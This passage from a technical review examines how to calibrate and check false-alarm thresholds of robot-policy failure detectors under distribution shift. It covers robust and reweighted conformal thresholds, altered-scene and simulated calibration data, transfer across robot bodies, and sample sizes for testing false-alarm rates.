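*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that such ratios are hard to compute, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has limited the practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift. Even exact ratios would not help a detector that reads the policy's activations, because those activations change when the policy does.

### Thresholds that allow for any shift of a given size

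Cauchois and colleagues avoid the ratio. The user chooses how large a shift to allow for, and the method finds a threshold that meets the target under every shift up to that size. This threshold is an ordinary quantile of the old scores at a stricter level.

When the shift is measured in total variation distance, the user subtracts the allowed shift from the target error rate. For a 10% target and an allowed shift of 4 percentage points, the user calibrates at 6%. If the allowed shift is as large as the target, no finite threshold can guarantee the target.

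Cauchois and colleagues use other measures of distance, including one based on the variance $v$ of the weights. If the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of $a$ on old successes, the worst rate under any shift of this size is

$$a + \sqrt{v\,a(1-a)}.$$

In the clutter example, $v = 0.75 \times 0.6^2 + 0.25 \times 1.8^2 = 1.08$. To keep the worst-case false-alarm rate at 10%, $a$ must be about 0.8%, which takes at least 126 old successes. With unlimited rollouts, the threshold is 3.37, compared with 2.58 after reweighting, because it has to work without knowing the direction of the shift. The false-alarm rate at the new site is only 2%, but the detector catches 36% of failures in plain scenes, compared with 66% after reweighting.

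A robust threshold can cover new objects or an updated policy if the scores shift by no more than the allowed amount. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate a plausible size for that shift from existing data, and describe their approach as well motivated but heuristic.

### Uses on robots

No published robot failure detector appears to weight its calibration rollouts. Rajaprakash and colleagues instead respond to the shift by collecting rollouts in altered scenes.

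The closest test of weighting is the Franka experiment of Mittal and Gupta. They used a world model that predicts the next camera frame from recent frames and the robot's motion, and set a threshold on its prediction error. The data were 192 recorded steps of picking, pushing and folding. To create a shift, they sampled small motions more often for calibration and large motions more often for testing. They chose motion size without looking at the errors, but larger motions did turn out to have larger errors. A prediction error above the threshold corresponds to a false alarm. With a 10% target:

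| Distance between calibration and test data | No weights | Estimated weights | Estimated weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample (uncapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 500 |
| 25% | 18.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 366 |
| 46% | 31.0% | 8.2% | 9.2% | 175 |
| 64% | 45.0% | 9.1% | 16.2% | 73 |

Weighting corrected even the largest shift but left only 73 effective samples out of 500. Capping the weights raised the effective sample size to 125 but also increased the error rate to 16.2%.

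The test conditions favoured the method. The classifier received the single feature that defined the shift, and its mathematical form matched the true ratio exactly. The 500 calibration samples and 10,000 test samples were drawn with replacement from the same 192 steps. An engineer with images of a new workshop would have none of these advantages.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) tested robust thresholds on a monitor that predicts whether a system will satisfy a written specification. In a simulated aircraft example, the monitor reached its 80% coverage target with a robust threshold but not with an ordinary one. In another simulation, a Franka arm had to show a box to a human inspector at moderate speed and then put it down. The shift moved the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre along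 each of two axes. For one version of the monitor, the estimated distance between old and new scores was 5.1 percentage points. A robust threshold can handle a shift of that size with the paper's 20% error target, but with a 5% target no finite threshold would be possible.

To validate the method, the team estimated the distance from 800 trajectories in the shifted setting. They suggest treating the size as a tuning parameter in practice. An engineer with 800 new trajectories would not need a robust threshold, since 19 successes among them would be enough to calibrate directly. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same kind of threshold and also assumes a known limit on the shift.

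The 3,180 annotated episodes released with *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* could provide a first test of weighting for failure alarms. A team could calibrate on successes from one mix of LIBERO-X skills, test on another mix of the same skills, and compare false-alarm rates with and without weights. Because the mix would be known exactly, any excess false alarms left after weighting would have to come from the small effective sample or from scores that differ within a skill.

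## Calibrating with simulated, perturbed or demonstration data

Reweighting old rollouts cannot produce scores for a scene that never appeared in them. An engineer can try to produce such scores with little effort by altering familiar scenes and rerunning the policy, running it in a simulator, or scoring existing human demonstrations of the task.

A detector trained on simulated or altered rollouts keeps its false-alarm guarantee if its threshold is set on real successes from the new task, because the rank argument does not depend on how the detector was trained. If the threshold is set on such substitute data, the guarantee no longer applies, and the threshold works only to the extent that substitute and real successes receive similar scores.

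### Altered scenes and reworded instructions

Rajaprakash and colleagues built SAFECAST on the first substitute, rerunning the policy on familiar tasks after changing the scene or the wording but not the goal. In simulation, they added distractor objects to tasks in which the arm puts a black bowl on a plate, and had ChatGPT paraphrase each instruction three ways. On a real Franka arm, they reworded "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl", or placed a plush toy beside the cube.

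Running the policy again in the altered scene is essential because the robot may take a different path or fail there. The new rollouts record both its behaviour and the corresponding scores.

SAFECAST keeps SAFE's detector design and time-varying threshold, but adds the altered rollouts to the detector's training set, its calibration set or both. It tests these three variants and the unmodified SAFE in simulation, on 2,406 perturbed LIBERO-Plus rollouts per policy, and on the real robot with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

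The table gives F1, averaged over nine target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90% and 30 random seeds. The numbers in brackets are what the paper calls ROC-AUC.

| Use of altered rollouts | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SAFE) | 0.71 (0.33) | 0.86 (0.59) | 0.41 (0.26) | 0.75 (0.55) |
| Training only | 0.75 (0.43) | 0.87 (0.65) | 0.58 (0.26) | 0.81 (0.66) |
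| Calibration only | 0.74 (0.44) | 0.86 (0.68) | 0.45 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.66) |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.75 (0.45) | 0.87 (0.80) | 0.54 (0.38) | 0.81 (0.67) |
| Alarm on every rollout | 0.53 (0) | 0.83 (0) | 0.73 (0) | 0.77 (0) |

Using altered rollouts improved on SAFE in every setting, but on the real robot with π0 no variant came close to the F1 of 0.73 that an alarm would get by always sounding. SAFECAST reached only 0.67 there, even at the 90% target, the highest target the team tested. F1 gives no credit for staying silent on successful rollouts, so a constant alarm scores well when failures are common. If a share $p$ of rollouts fail, its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, so a score of 0.73 means that about 58% of those test rollouts were failures.

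Averaging over the nine targets also obscures performance at the low false-alarm targets that matter, because five of the nine allow the detector to interrupt at least half of all successes. At a 10% target, SAFECAST's F1 on real π0 was 0.30, which at this failure rate means it caught about a fifth of failures, compared with a tenth for SAFE. The training-only variant caught about a third but raised more false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was probably at least 17%, because the area under its curve up to that target was 0.058, and this area cannot exceed the share of failures caught times the false-alarm rate.

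The bracketed numbers are not comparable with the ROC-AUC values in *SAFE*, which ranks rollouts by peak score without a threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues plot the share of failures caught against the actual false-alarm rate at each target false-alarm rate. Their published values match the area under this curve between the 10% and 90% targets. If the actual rates equalled the targets, a perfect detector would score 0.80 and a random one 0.40. A detector that always raises an alarm scores zero because its curve is a single point.

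### The false-alarm rates behind the F1 values

The paper does not list false-alarm rates, but its numbers determine them for simulated π0. It reports that nearly all detectors for this policy caught every failure at every target. The test set had 860 failures and 1,546 successes, so any F1 below 1 comes from false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is

$$f = \frac{2 \times 860}{1546}\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right).$$

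| Target rate | SAFE | Training only | Calibration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 47% | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| 90% | 59% | 57% | 59% | 58% |

If the detectors missed a few failures, the true rates are slightly lower. The areas in the paper agree with these rates to within about a point, because when a detector catches every failure, the area is the distance between its lowest and highest false-alarm rates. The rise from 0.33 to 0.45 on simulated π0 therefore comes from SAFECAST's lowest false-alarm rate being 13% instead of 27%, and doesn't show that SAFECAST ranks failures better.

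This improvement is more useful to an operator than better ranking. Adding altered successes to the calibration set, without changing the detector, removed most of the excess false alarms at the 10% target. At loose targets, every variant raised far fewer false alarms than allowed, so scores probably vary more among the test successes than among the calibration successes, with more at both extremes.

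The effect doesn't carry over to every policy. For simulated OpenVLA at a 10% target, calibrating on altered rollouts left F1 at 0.88, while adding them to both sets raised it to 0.94. SAFECAST's largest gain in area, 0.20 on simulated OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after correction for twelve comparisons because it varied widely between random seeds.

The real-robot thresholds came from very little data. The π0 calibration set held 14 ordinary successes and 9 altered ones. With 14 ordinary successes, the corrected rank rule gives a finite threshold only for target false-alarm rates of 6.7% and above. The paper reports alarms at targets of 2% and 5%, so it apparently used an uncorrected quantile.

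### What altered rollouts can guarantee

Calibrating a threshold on both ordinary and altered successful rollouts limits the average false alarm rate on new rollouts from the same mixture. Rajaprakash and colleagues claim only this, and say their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

If successes in altered scenes score higher, as the cloths did beside the drawers, a detector calibrated on the mixture will exceed its target false alarm rate on a robot that works only in altered scenes. Calibrating on the altered successes alone would avoid this, but only if the workshop's clutter resembles the clutter the engineer arranged.

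The team also tried three lighting conditions, three table surfaces, passive-voice instructions and instructions with a negation, such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Pooling all the alterations generally gave worse detection than using distractors and paraphrases alone, although the average area for π0 rose. The detector had the same number of training updates however large the pool was, so a larger pool left fewer updates for each kind of scene. An engineer should therefore choose alterations by what the new site will contain and check whether each one helps.

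### Training in simulation and calibrating on the real robot

In another experiment, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained the detector on simulated π0 rollouts and set its threshold on altered real rollouts. On real π0 rollouts, its average F1 was 0.52 and its area 0.41, compared with 0.48 and 0.23 for a detector trained and calibrated on only real rollouts.

That comparison uses a weak baseline. When SAFECAST was trained and calibrated on altered rollouts from the real robot, its F1 was 0.54, slightly above the simulation-trained detector's, and its area under the curve was 0.38, slightly below. Training in simulation therefore seems to have worked about as well as training on the real robot, but the simulation-trained detector still scored well below a constant alarm, which had an F1 of 0.73.

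Matching real training is useful because there were 539 simulated π0 training rollouts and only 76 real ones. It is also somewhat surprising, because the simulated and real robots ran separately fine-tuned versions of π0, and SAFE needed a new detector for each of its separately trained checkpoints. The real robot's checkpoint was only lightly fine-tuned, which may have kept its activations close to those of the simulated robot's checkpoint.

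This division of labour is the safest use of a simulator, because a bad one then costs missed failures instead of extra false alarms.

### Correcting a simulated false-alarm rate

A simulator can also estimate the false-alarm rate of a given threshold, if a few real runs correct the estimate. The statistical method, prediction-powered inference, combines many predictions with a small number of exact measurements. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) uses it to estimate a policy's average performance, and the same calculation works for false-alarm rates.

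The engineer copies $n$ real scenes into the simulator and runs the policy in both versions. For pair $i$, $A_i$ is 1 if the real success raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and $B_i$ is the same for the simulated success. A further $N$ simulated successes have no real counterpart. The estimate is

$$\hat f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} B_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - B_i).$$

The first term is the simulated false-alarm rate, and the second, called the rectifier, measures the simulator's error. If 6% of 1,000 simulated successes raise an alarm, and 40 pairs contain three more real alarms than simulated ones, the estimate is $6\% + 3/40 = 13.5\%$.

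Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(A-B)}{n} + \frac{\text{var}(B)}{N}}.$$

If three pairs raised an alarm only in reality and none only in simulation, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. If four did so only in reality and one only in simulation, the estimate is the same but the standard error rises to 5.5 points. Almost all of the error comes from the 40 pairs, so running 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000 would still leave a standard error of 4.2 points in the first case.

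The simulator may have reduced the number of real successes needed. If 5 of the 40 real successes raised alarms, the real data alone give an alarm rate of 12.5% with a standard error of 5.2 points. Reducing the standard error to 4.2 points without the simulator would take about 61 real successes, 21 more than were used. In general, a simulator helps only if real and simulated alarms tend to occur in the same scenes. With alarm rates of 13.5% on real data and 6% in simulation, the correlation between real and simulated alarms must exceed 0.35, or adding the simulator makes the estimate worse.

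Badithela and colleagues show how fragile the correlation between real and simulated performance is. They tested policies on a real Franka arm and in a matched simulation, giving partial credit for grasping an object without placing it. For a policy trained on a single task, real and simulated scores on 60 objects had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%.

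For π0, the correlation was 0.59 when the object could start in any of four positions, and the saving was over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and there was no saving. The simulation correctly showed that one position was harder than the rest, but it could not predict the smaller differences among the others. False alarms in a single task may often come from smaller differences like these.

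Two of the team's precautions apply equally to alarms. They used the same random seed in simulation and in the real world, and for each real starting point they averaged 20 simulated runs from starting points within a 2-centimetre square, which makes the simulated result less noisy. They also used confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. Only three pairs disagree, which is too few for the normal approximation behind an interval of 13.5% plus or minus two standard errors.

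### Pairs that succeed in only one world

The false-alarm rate is computed only from successes, but a robot can succeed in a real scene and fail in the simulated copy, or the reverse. Dropping these mismatched pairs biases the estimate, because a scene where only the real robot succeeds is probably hard, and real successes there are likely to get high failure scores.

Suppose the engineer runs 100 scenes in both worlds, with the following results:

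| Outcome | Scenes | Real successes with an alarm | Simulated successes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| Success in reality only | 20 | 6 | – |
| Success in simulation only | 10 | – | 1 |
| Failure in both | 30 | – | – |

The 40 matching pairs give the 13.5% estimate. But 11 of the 60 real successes raised an alarm, a rate of 18.3%.

Using every scene removes the bias. Over all scenes, the engineer estimates the share of attempts that succeed with an alarm and the share that succeed at all. The engineer then corrects each share with the 100 pairs and divides the first by the second. Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 simulated attempts succeeded and 60 of those raised an alarm. The share that succeeded with an alarm is 3% in simulation, and adding the pairs' correction of $(11-3)/100$ gives 11%. The share that succeeded at all is 50%, and adding the correction of $(60-50)/100$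 gives 60%. The ratio is 18.3%, which is the correct value.

Adding the 2,000 simulated attempts barely reduces the standard error, from 5.0 points with the 60 real successes alone to about 4.8. The 30 scenes whose outcomes differ between simulation and reality add enough noise to cancel most of the benefit. A simulator whose successes don't match the real ones scene by scene can still be used to train a detector, but is poor for measuring false alarms.

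### From a corrected rate to a threshold

An engineer who keeps the peak score of every run can recompute the estimate for any threshold. The engineer can then test candidate thresholds in a fixed order, as Learn-then-Test does, starting from the highest and stopping before the first one whose upper confidence limit exceeds the target.

The simulator contributes little here at strict targets. If none of 40 real successes raises an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 7.2%, since $0.928^{40}$ is about 5%. The correction relies on the same 40 pairs, so it cannot reduce that limit. The 40 real successes are also more than enough to set a 5% threshold directly from their ranks.

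Simulated successes are more useful when real ones are scarce. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines conformal calibration on real data alone with calibration on pooled real and synthetic data. A simple alarm rule of this kind uses the pooled threshold but keeps it between two thresholds set on the real successes alone. The upper limit is the threshold for the intended false-alarm rate, say 10%, and the lower limit is the threshold for a looser rate, say 20%. Because the final threshold is never below the lower limit, the average false-alarm rate is at most 20%, however poor the simulator is.

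With five real successes, the rule sets the threshold to the higher of their largest peak score and the pooled threshold. As when old rollouts supplement five new ones, the average false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 6, and simulated successes that score too high make the detector miss more failures. If simulated and real successes score alike, the rate is at most about 10%. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) also combines a few real calibration points with many synthetic ones, and aims for guarantees that hold for any pair of real and synthetic distributions.

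### Calibrating on the policy's own demonstrations

Demonstrations are probably the easiest substitute for calibration rollouts to obtain, since people often record 20 to 100 of them, all successful, to teach a policy a task. Agia tried setting the threshold on the demonstrations that had trained the policy. False alarms increased significantly, though the dissertation gives no figures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), the earlier paper on the same detector, reports the same result.

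Agia's explanation is that the policy visits different states from the demonstrator. In a demonstration, a competent person controls the arm, so every image shows a state that person reached. Scoring the demonstration means computing the policy's actions in each of these states without executing them. In a rollout, the policy's small errors move the arm to slightly unfamiliar positions, where the policy makes further errors.

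In the standard worst-case calculation, the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step on the demonstrator's path, and one error can spoil all the remaining steps. The expected number of errors over $T$ steps is then up to about $\epsilon T^2/2$, compared with $\epsilon T$ if errors did not compound. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$ and 80 steps, this is 3.2 errors instead of 0.08. Most successful rollouts stay far from the worst case, but their consecutive action chunks still differ more than on a demonstration. Agia's score adds up these differences over the rollout, so even slight ones can push a successful rollout over a threshold set on demonstrations.

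Human demonstrations follow different paths from robot rollouts, and calibrating on them is probably even less reliable when the policy was trained on the same demonstrations, because it has learned to reproduce exactly those actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* suggests that overlap between a detector's training and calibration rollouts may have contributed to its missed false-alarm targets. Calibrating on demonstrations held out of the policy's training would remove the effect of reuse, but human and robot paths would still differ.

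Selecting calibration rollouts can cause a milder version of the same error. For each simulated task, Agia collected 50 successful rollouts and removed by hand those in which the robot jittered or otherwise behaved unacceptably. This keeps the detector sensitive to such behaviour, but the false-alarm guarantee then covers only clean successes. If 10% of successes are jittery and the detector flags all of them, along with 5% of clean successes, the overall false-alarm rate is 14.5%. A rollout judged too clumsy for calibration should therefore also count as a failure when the engineer measures false alarms.

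Demonstrations are still good training data for a detector. Huang and colleagues trained their surgical-robot detector on demonstrations but set its threshold using policy rollouts.

### Choosing between the substitutes

| Use | What it guarantees | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Train on any substitute, calibrate on real successes of the new task | the target rate, on average over calibration sets | how many failures the detector catches |
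| Calibrate on altered scenes | the target rate for the same mixture of alterations | false alarms in similar scenes |
| Calibrate on simulated successes alone | nothing about the real robot | a provisional threshold for the first attempts |
| Correct a simulated rate with random real pairs | a confidence interval for the real rate | the width of that interval, if alarms coincide |
| Confine a pooled threshold by real successes | the looser of two targets | closeness to the stricter target |
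| Calibrate on demonstrations | nothing, and false alarms probably exceed the target | – |

Before a robot first attempts a new task, altered scenes are the best-supported source for a provisional threshold, because the scores come from the real robot and SAFECAST has measured the benefit on two policies. Once five real successes are available, they should set a minimum for that threshold, and once there are nineteen, they can replace it for a 5% target.

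## Moving a detector to another robot body or camera setup

Altered and simulated rollouts help when the task or scene is new. A new arm, a moved camera or a retrained policy causes a different problem, because it can change the scale of the failure score even on a task the robot already performs well. Roboticists call a robot's body, gripper, cameras and controller its embodiment.

### Which parts of a score depend on the robot

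SAFE and VLA-TuG take a policy's activations as input, and training fits them to the activations of that particular policy. If an engineer reordered the numbers in one layer and rearranged the surrounding weights to match, the robot would move exactly as before, but the detector would receive its inputs in the wrong order. Separately trained policies differ by far more than the order of their activations.

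The typical size of a score can also change. The feature score in *VLA-FAIL* is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the current activations are from those on the policy's training data, relative to the spread of the training activations. On the training data, this distance averages about the number of features. A policy with 2,048 features per planned action therefore scores about twice as high as one with 1,024, even when nothing is wrong.

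How often the robot calls its policy depends on its controller's speed and on how many planned actions it executes before planning again. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (VLA-TuG) gives these figures for three setups, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Setup | Actions per call | Actions per second | Time between calls | Calls in 40 seconds |
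|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T, simulated LIBERO-X | 8 | 20 | 400 ms | 100 |
| π0.5, simulated LIBERO-10 | 5 | 20 | 250 ms | 160 |
| GR00T, real Kinova arm | 6 | 50 | 120 ms | 333 |

Scores built on actions don't depend on the meaning of activations, but they do depend on the length of the action chunk and on the number and units of the action dimensions. ActProbe uses two such signals. One is the magnitude of the chunk, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The other is the disagreement between consecutive chunks, the squared difference on the steps they share, averaged over steps and dimensions. Their formulas imply the following changes:

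| Change on the new robot | Magnitude | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 50 steps instead of 10 | × 2.2 | no fixed factor |
| A second arm that moves like the first | × 1.4 | unchanged |
| A second arm that stays still, with all its actions at zero | unchanged | halved |
| All actions in millimetres instead of metres | × 1,000 | × 1,000,000 |

The disagreement has no fixed factor in the first row because longer chunks share steps further in the future, which are harder to predict. ActProbe standardises both signals by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation come from the old robot, every factor in the table remains. Computing them from the new robot's rollouts removes the differences in units, but if most of those rollouts fail, a failing robot's signals will look normal.

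*VLA-FAIL* depends less on the particular robot. Its action score uses only the three coordinates of the gripper's position, which any controller can supply, and divides the disagreement along each axis by the distance the robot plans to move along it. A 5-millimetre disagreement during a 50-millimetre movement scores 0.1 in any unit of length. This division improved a combined measure of precision and detection delay from 0.38 to 0.28 (lower is better) on one simulated suite, with a smaller gain on real tasks. The measure is computed over all possible thresholds, separately for each setup, so it doesn't show that one threshold works across robots.

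Two settings in the VLA-FAIL score still need conversion. The first is the minimum distance that prevents division by nearly zero, because it has units. The second is the fraction of its previous value that the score keeps at each policy call. At 90%, an old disagreement loses half its weight after 6.6 calls, which takes 2.6 seconds at 400 milliseconds per call and 0.8 seconds at 120. Keeping 97% per call on the faster robot would restore the original half-life.

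Cameras affect the policy's activations directly. VLA-TuG averages the activations separately for a fixed camera, a wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. Without a wrist camera, a third of the list is missing, which an engineer will notice. If someone moves the fixed camera by 10 centimetres, the list keeps its length and the detector returns a plausible score that may be wrong. Scores computed from the policy's actions don't use the images, but they change if the new view makes the policy move differently.

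### The step-count problem

SAFE-MLP adds up one output per policy call, so its score grows with the number of calls. Suppose a robot calls its policy 100 times during a 40-second task, and the output is 0.1 per call in successful rollouts. Those rollouts end with a score of 10, below a threshold of 12. If a new robot calls its policy 200 times in the same 40 seconds, with the same output per call, its successful rollouts reach 20. Each raises an alarm at call 121, about 24 seconds into the task, so the false-alarm rate is 100% even though the new robot works as well as the old one.

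Moving a detector in the opposite direction makes it miss failures. If the threshold of 24 that suits the robot with 200 calls is used on the robot with 100 calls, a failed rollout would need an average output above 0.24 to trigger an alarm, instead of 0.12.

An engineer can divide the sum by the number of calls so far. Successes then score 0.1 on both robots, and the threshold becomes 0.12. But an average over the first few calls is noisy. If single outputs in successful rollouts vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first output exceeds 0.12 in about a third of successes. Ignoring the first few seconds avoids these false alarms but leaves the robot unmonitored during that time. Dividing by the number of calls the time limit allows also avoids them, provided the limit is equally generous on both robots.

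Indexing by task time multiplies each output by the time until the next call. Successes then score $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 4$ on the old robot and $200 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 4$ on the new one, and the threshold becomes 4.8. This corrects for a robot that plans more often, but not for one that moves more slowly. If the new arm needs 80 seconds, its successes reach 8, which is above the threshold, and all of them raise alarms again.

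A time-varying threshold needs the same conversion. If the gripper closes 12 seconds into the task, that is call 30 on the old robot and call 60 on the new one. Looking up the threshold by elapsed seconds instead of call number fixes this, as long as both arms reach each stage at the same time.

Rescaling the output is not enough for detectors with a recurrent network, such as SAFE-LSTM, VLA-TuG and ActProbe, because their memory changes at every call. VLA-TuG's memory updates every 400 milliseconds in simulation and every 120 milliseconds on the Kinova arm. To use a simulation-trained version on the Kinova, an engineer could give it only every third call, or one every 360 milliseconds, but the detector could then react up to 240 milliseconds later.

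Recalibrating on successful rollouts of the new robot corrects for call rate, speed and units at once, and it is the only one of these repairs that restores the conformal guarantee. It needs at least 19 successes for a 5% target, and it cannot help if failures on the new robot no longer score above successes. Converting the score to seconds first is still worthwhile, because it gives a better provisional threshold while the successes accumulate.

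### Evidence from other robots and policies

Most researchers train a new detector instead of transferring an existing one. *SAFE* trains separate detectors for the Google Robot and the WidowX arm, whose policies have different feature spaces. It leaves transfer between robots as an open question and doesn't report testing either detector on the other robot.

VLA-TuG also trained new detectors for its Kinova arm, using rollouts of the policy fine-tuned for that arm. Training a detector took under 7 seconds on LIBERO-X, so nearly all of the time goes into collecting rollouts.

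Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on a simulated Franka arm in RoboCasa, a benchmark of household tasks, then tested it on picking tasks with a Unitree G1-D humanoid running the same GR00T policy. ActProbe did no better than a rule that always gives the same prediction. STAC-Single, the one-sample version of Agia's comparison of action chunks, was right in only 1 of 24 rollouts.

An uninformative score would rarely be wrong in 23 of 24 rollouts. Either STAC-Single tended to rank successes above failures, or most rollouts had the same outcome and nearly all their scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold, as in the step-count example. The published counts don't separate successes from failures, so we can't tell which happened or calculate a false-alarm rate for any of the detectors. The test also changed the robot body and the tasks while moving from simulation to reality, so the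 cause of the errors is unclear.

In a more controlled test, Huang and colleagues changed only the policy, applying the ActProbe trained on GR00T to π0.5 on the same simulated benchmark without retraining. Over the first quarter of each rollout, its ROC-AUC ranged from 58.1% to 70.2% across six task categories. Detectors trained on π0.5 averaged 70.0% on seen tasks and 73.8% on unseen ones.

They see this as evidence of a failure signal that does not depend on the policy, but the signal is weak. If the scores of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold reset for a 10% false-alarm rate would catch 16% to 30% of failures that early. ROC-AUC also doesn't show whether GR00T's old threshold would have kept its false-alarm rate on π0.5.

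Action scores may also work less well on other benchmarks. VLA-TuG retrained ActProbe on LIBERO-X and reported early-detection scores of 12.6 on seen tasks and 22.7 on unseen ones, where random alarms score 20.

There is even less evidence on moved cameras. Jadhav and colleagues included camera changes among their simulated shifts, but their overall false-alarm rates also cover changes in lighting, objects and wear. The VLA-TuG experiments used LIBERO-10 episodes in which something blocks the fixed camera's view, but mixed them in equal parts with ordinary episodes. The released data might still allow a test of how a blocked view affects false alarms, by setting a threshold on successful episodes with a clear view and applying it to successful episodes with a blocked one.

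No published test appears to have measured whether a false-alarm target holds when a threshold moves from one robot body to another.

### What each kind of change requires

| | Same policy weights, new robot | Same robot, moved camera | Same robot, retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the activations | same | same | changes |
| Call rate and action units | often change | same | usually the same |
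| Camera images | change | change | same in the same state |
| Detector | convert time and units, then check the ranking | check the ranking | retrain if it reads activations |
| Threshold | reset | reset, unless the camera goes back | reset |

A detector that reads activations can still run on a new robot if the weights are unchanged, but images of an unfamiliar arm may produce activations unlike any in the detector's training data. The engineer should therefore keep the failed rollouts collected during recalibration and check whether the detector still scores them above the successful ones.

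The easiest fix for a moved camera is to put it back. The engineer can overlay the live image on the first frame of an old rollout and adjust the camera until they match. If the camera has to stay in its new position, the old recordings don't include that view. A simulator can re-render old simulated rollouts from the new viewpoint, but the policy might have acted differently with that view, so these images can be used to train the detector but not to set its threshold.

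After a policy update, the engineer can run stored images from old rollouts through the new policy and record its activations without moving the robot. These activations can help train a new detector, but they can't set its threshold because the old policy, not the new one, chose the robot's path. Demonstrations have the same limitation because a person chose the path. The feature score in *VLA-FAIL* needs a similar pass over the policy's fine-tuning data, which took 60 to 67 minutes, plus 3 minutes to compute statistics. Someone who has the policy but not the data can't do this.

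Light fine-tuning of a policy may not require a new detector. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector in simulation, and it still worked on a separately fine-tuned π0. But the fixed detector of Jadhav and colleagues was close to guessing after the task or policy version changed. It is therefore worth testing the old detector on a few dozen rollouts of the new policy before discarding it.

### An experiment to test false-alarm control across robots

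The experiment needs one policy that can control two robots, and one detector trained and calibrated on the first. The team would apply the same threshold to fresh successes on the same tasks in five conditions:

1. the original robot, unchanged;
2. the original robot, executing half as many actions per call, which doubles the call rate;
3. the original robot with its fixed camera moved by 10 centimetres;
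4. the original robot with a fine-tuned version of the policy;
5. the other robot with the original policy weights.

Testing the unchanged robot measures how far the threshold misses its target because of chance in the calibration set, which affects all five conditions equally. In each condition, the team would report the false-alarm rate under the old threshold, the old threshold converted to seconds, and a threshold reset using 19 separate successes. They would also report ROC-AUC to show whether a reset threshold still catches failures.

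To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% false-alarm rate from a 10% one, a laboratory needs about 200 successful attempts per condition. The Kinova policy succeeds 36% of the time, so this would take about 550 attempts per condition, or 18 hours at two minutes each. Detecting a rise from 10% to 39% takes only about 31 successes per condition. A laboratory could therefore run all five conditions in simulation and use the real robots to look for large increases.

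## Checking the false-alarm rate on the new task and in service

Published false-alarm rates on unseen tasks range from below the target to several times above it, so an operator can't use them to predict the rate on a particular new task. The operator can measure it roughly with a few dozen successful rollouts before the detector goes into service. Once alarms can stop the robot, the rate is harder to measure, because a stopped rollout doesn't show whether the robot would have succeeded.

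### A test before service

The same test works for any threshold, however the engineer chose it. The engineer fixes the detector and its threshold, then collects fresh successes under the same rules as for resetting a threshold: the number of successes is chosen beforehand, starting conditions are random, and alarms do not stop the robot. The engineer then counts the successes with at least one alarm and computes an exact binomial interval for the false-alarm rate.

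If 3 of 20 successes raise an alarm, the measured false-alarm rate is 15%. The 95% interval runs from about 3%, the rate at which three or more alarms in 20 would have a probability of only 2.5%, to about 38%, the rate at which three or fewer would have that probability. So the result is compatible with a detector that meets a 5% target and with one that interrupts a third of all successes. If 15 of 100 successes raise an alarm, the measured rate is also 15%, but the interval runs from 9% to 24%. For this reason, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the number of trials along with the percentage.

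If no alarm sounds in 30 successes, the rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, since $0.905^{30}$ is about 5%.

This is the Clopper–Pearson interval. It requires independent trials from one distribution, so *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses it to certify control policies, draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Twenty successes from four mug positions, five from each, would give an interval that is too narrow. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) calls the Clopper–Pearson bound loose and recommends less common bounds that need fewer rollouts.

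Showing that a false-alarm rate is low takes more data than many engineers expect. The table gives the maximum number of false alarms a detector can raise in testing for us to conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 10%. It also gives the chance that a detector with a true rate of 5% stays within that limit.

| Successes | Alarms allowed | Chance that a 5% detector passes |
|---|---|---|
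| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 76 | 3 | 47% |
| 180 | 11 | 81% |

A good detector will usually fail the shortest test, so a failure there is weak evidence against it.

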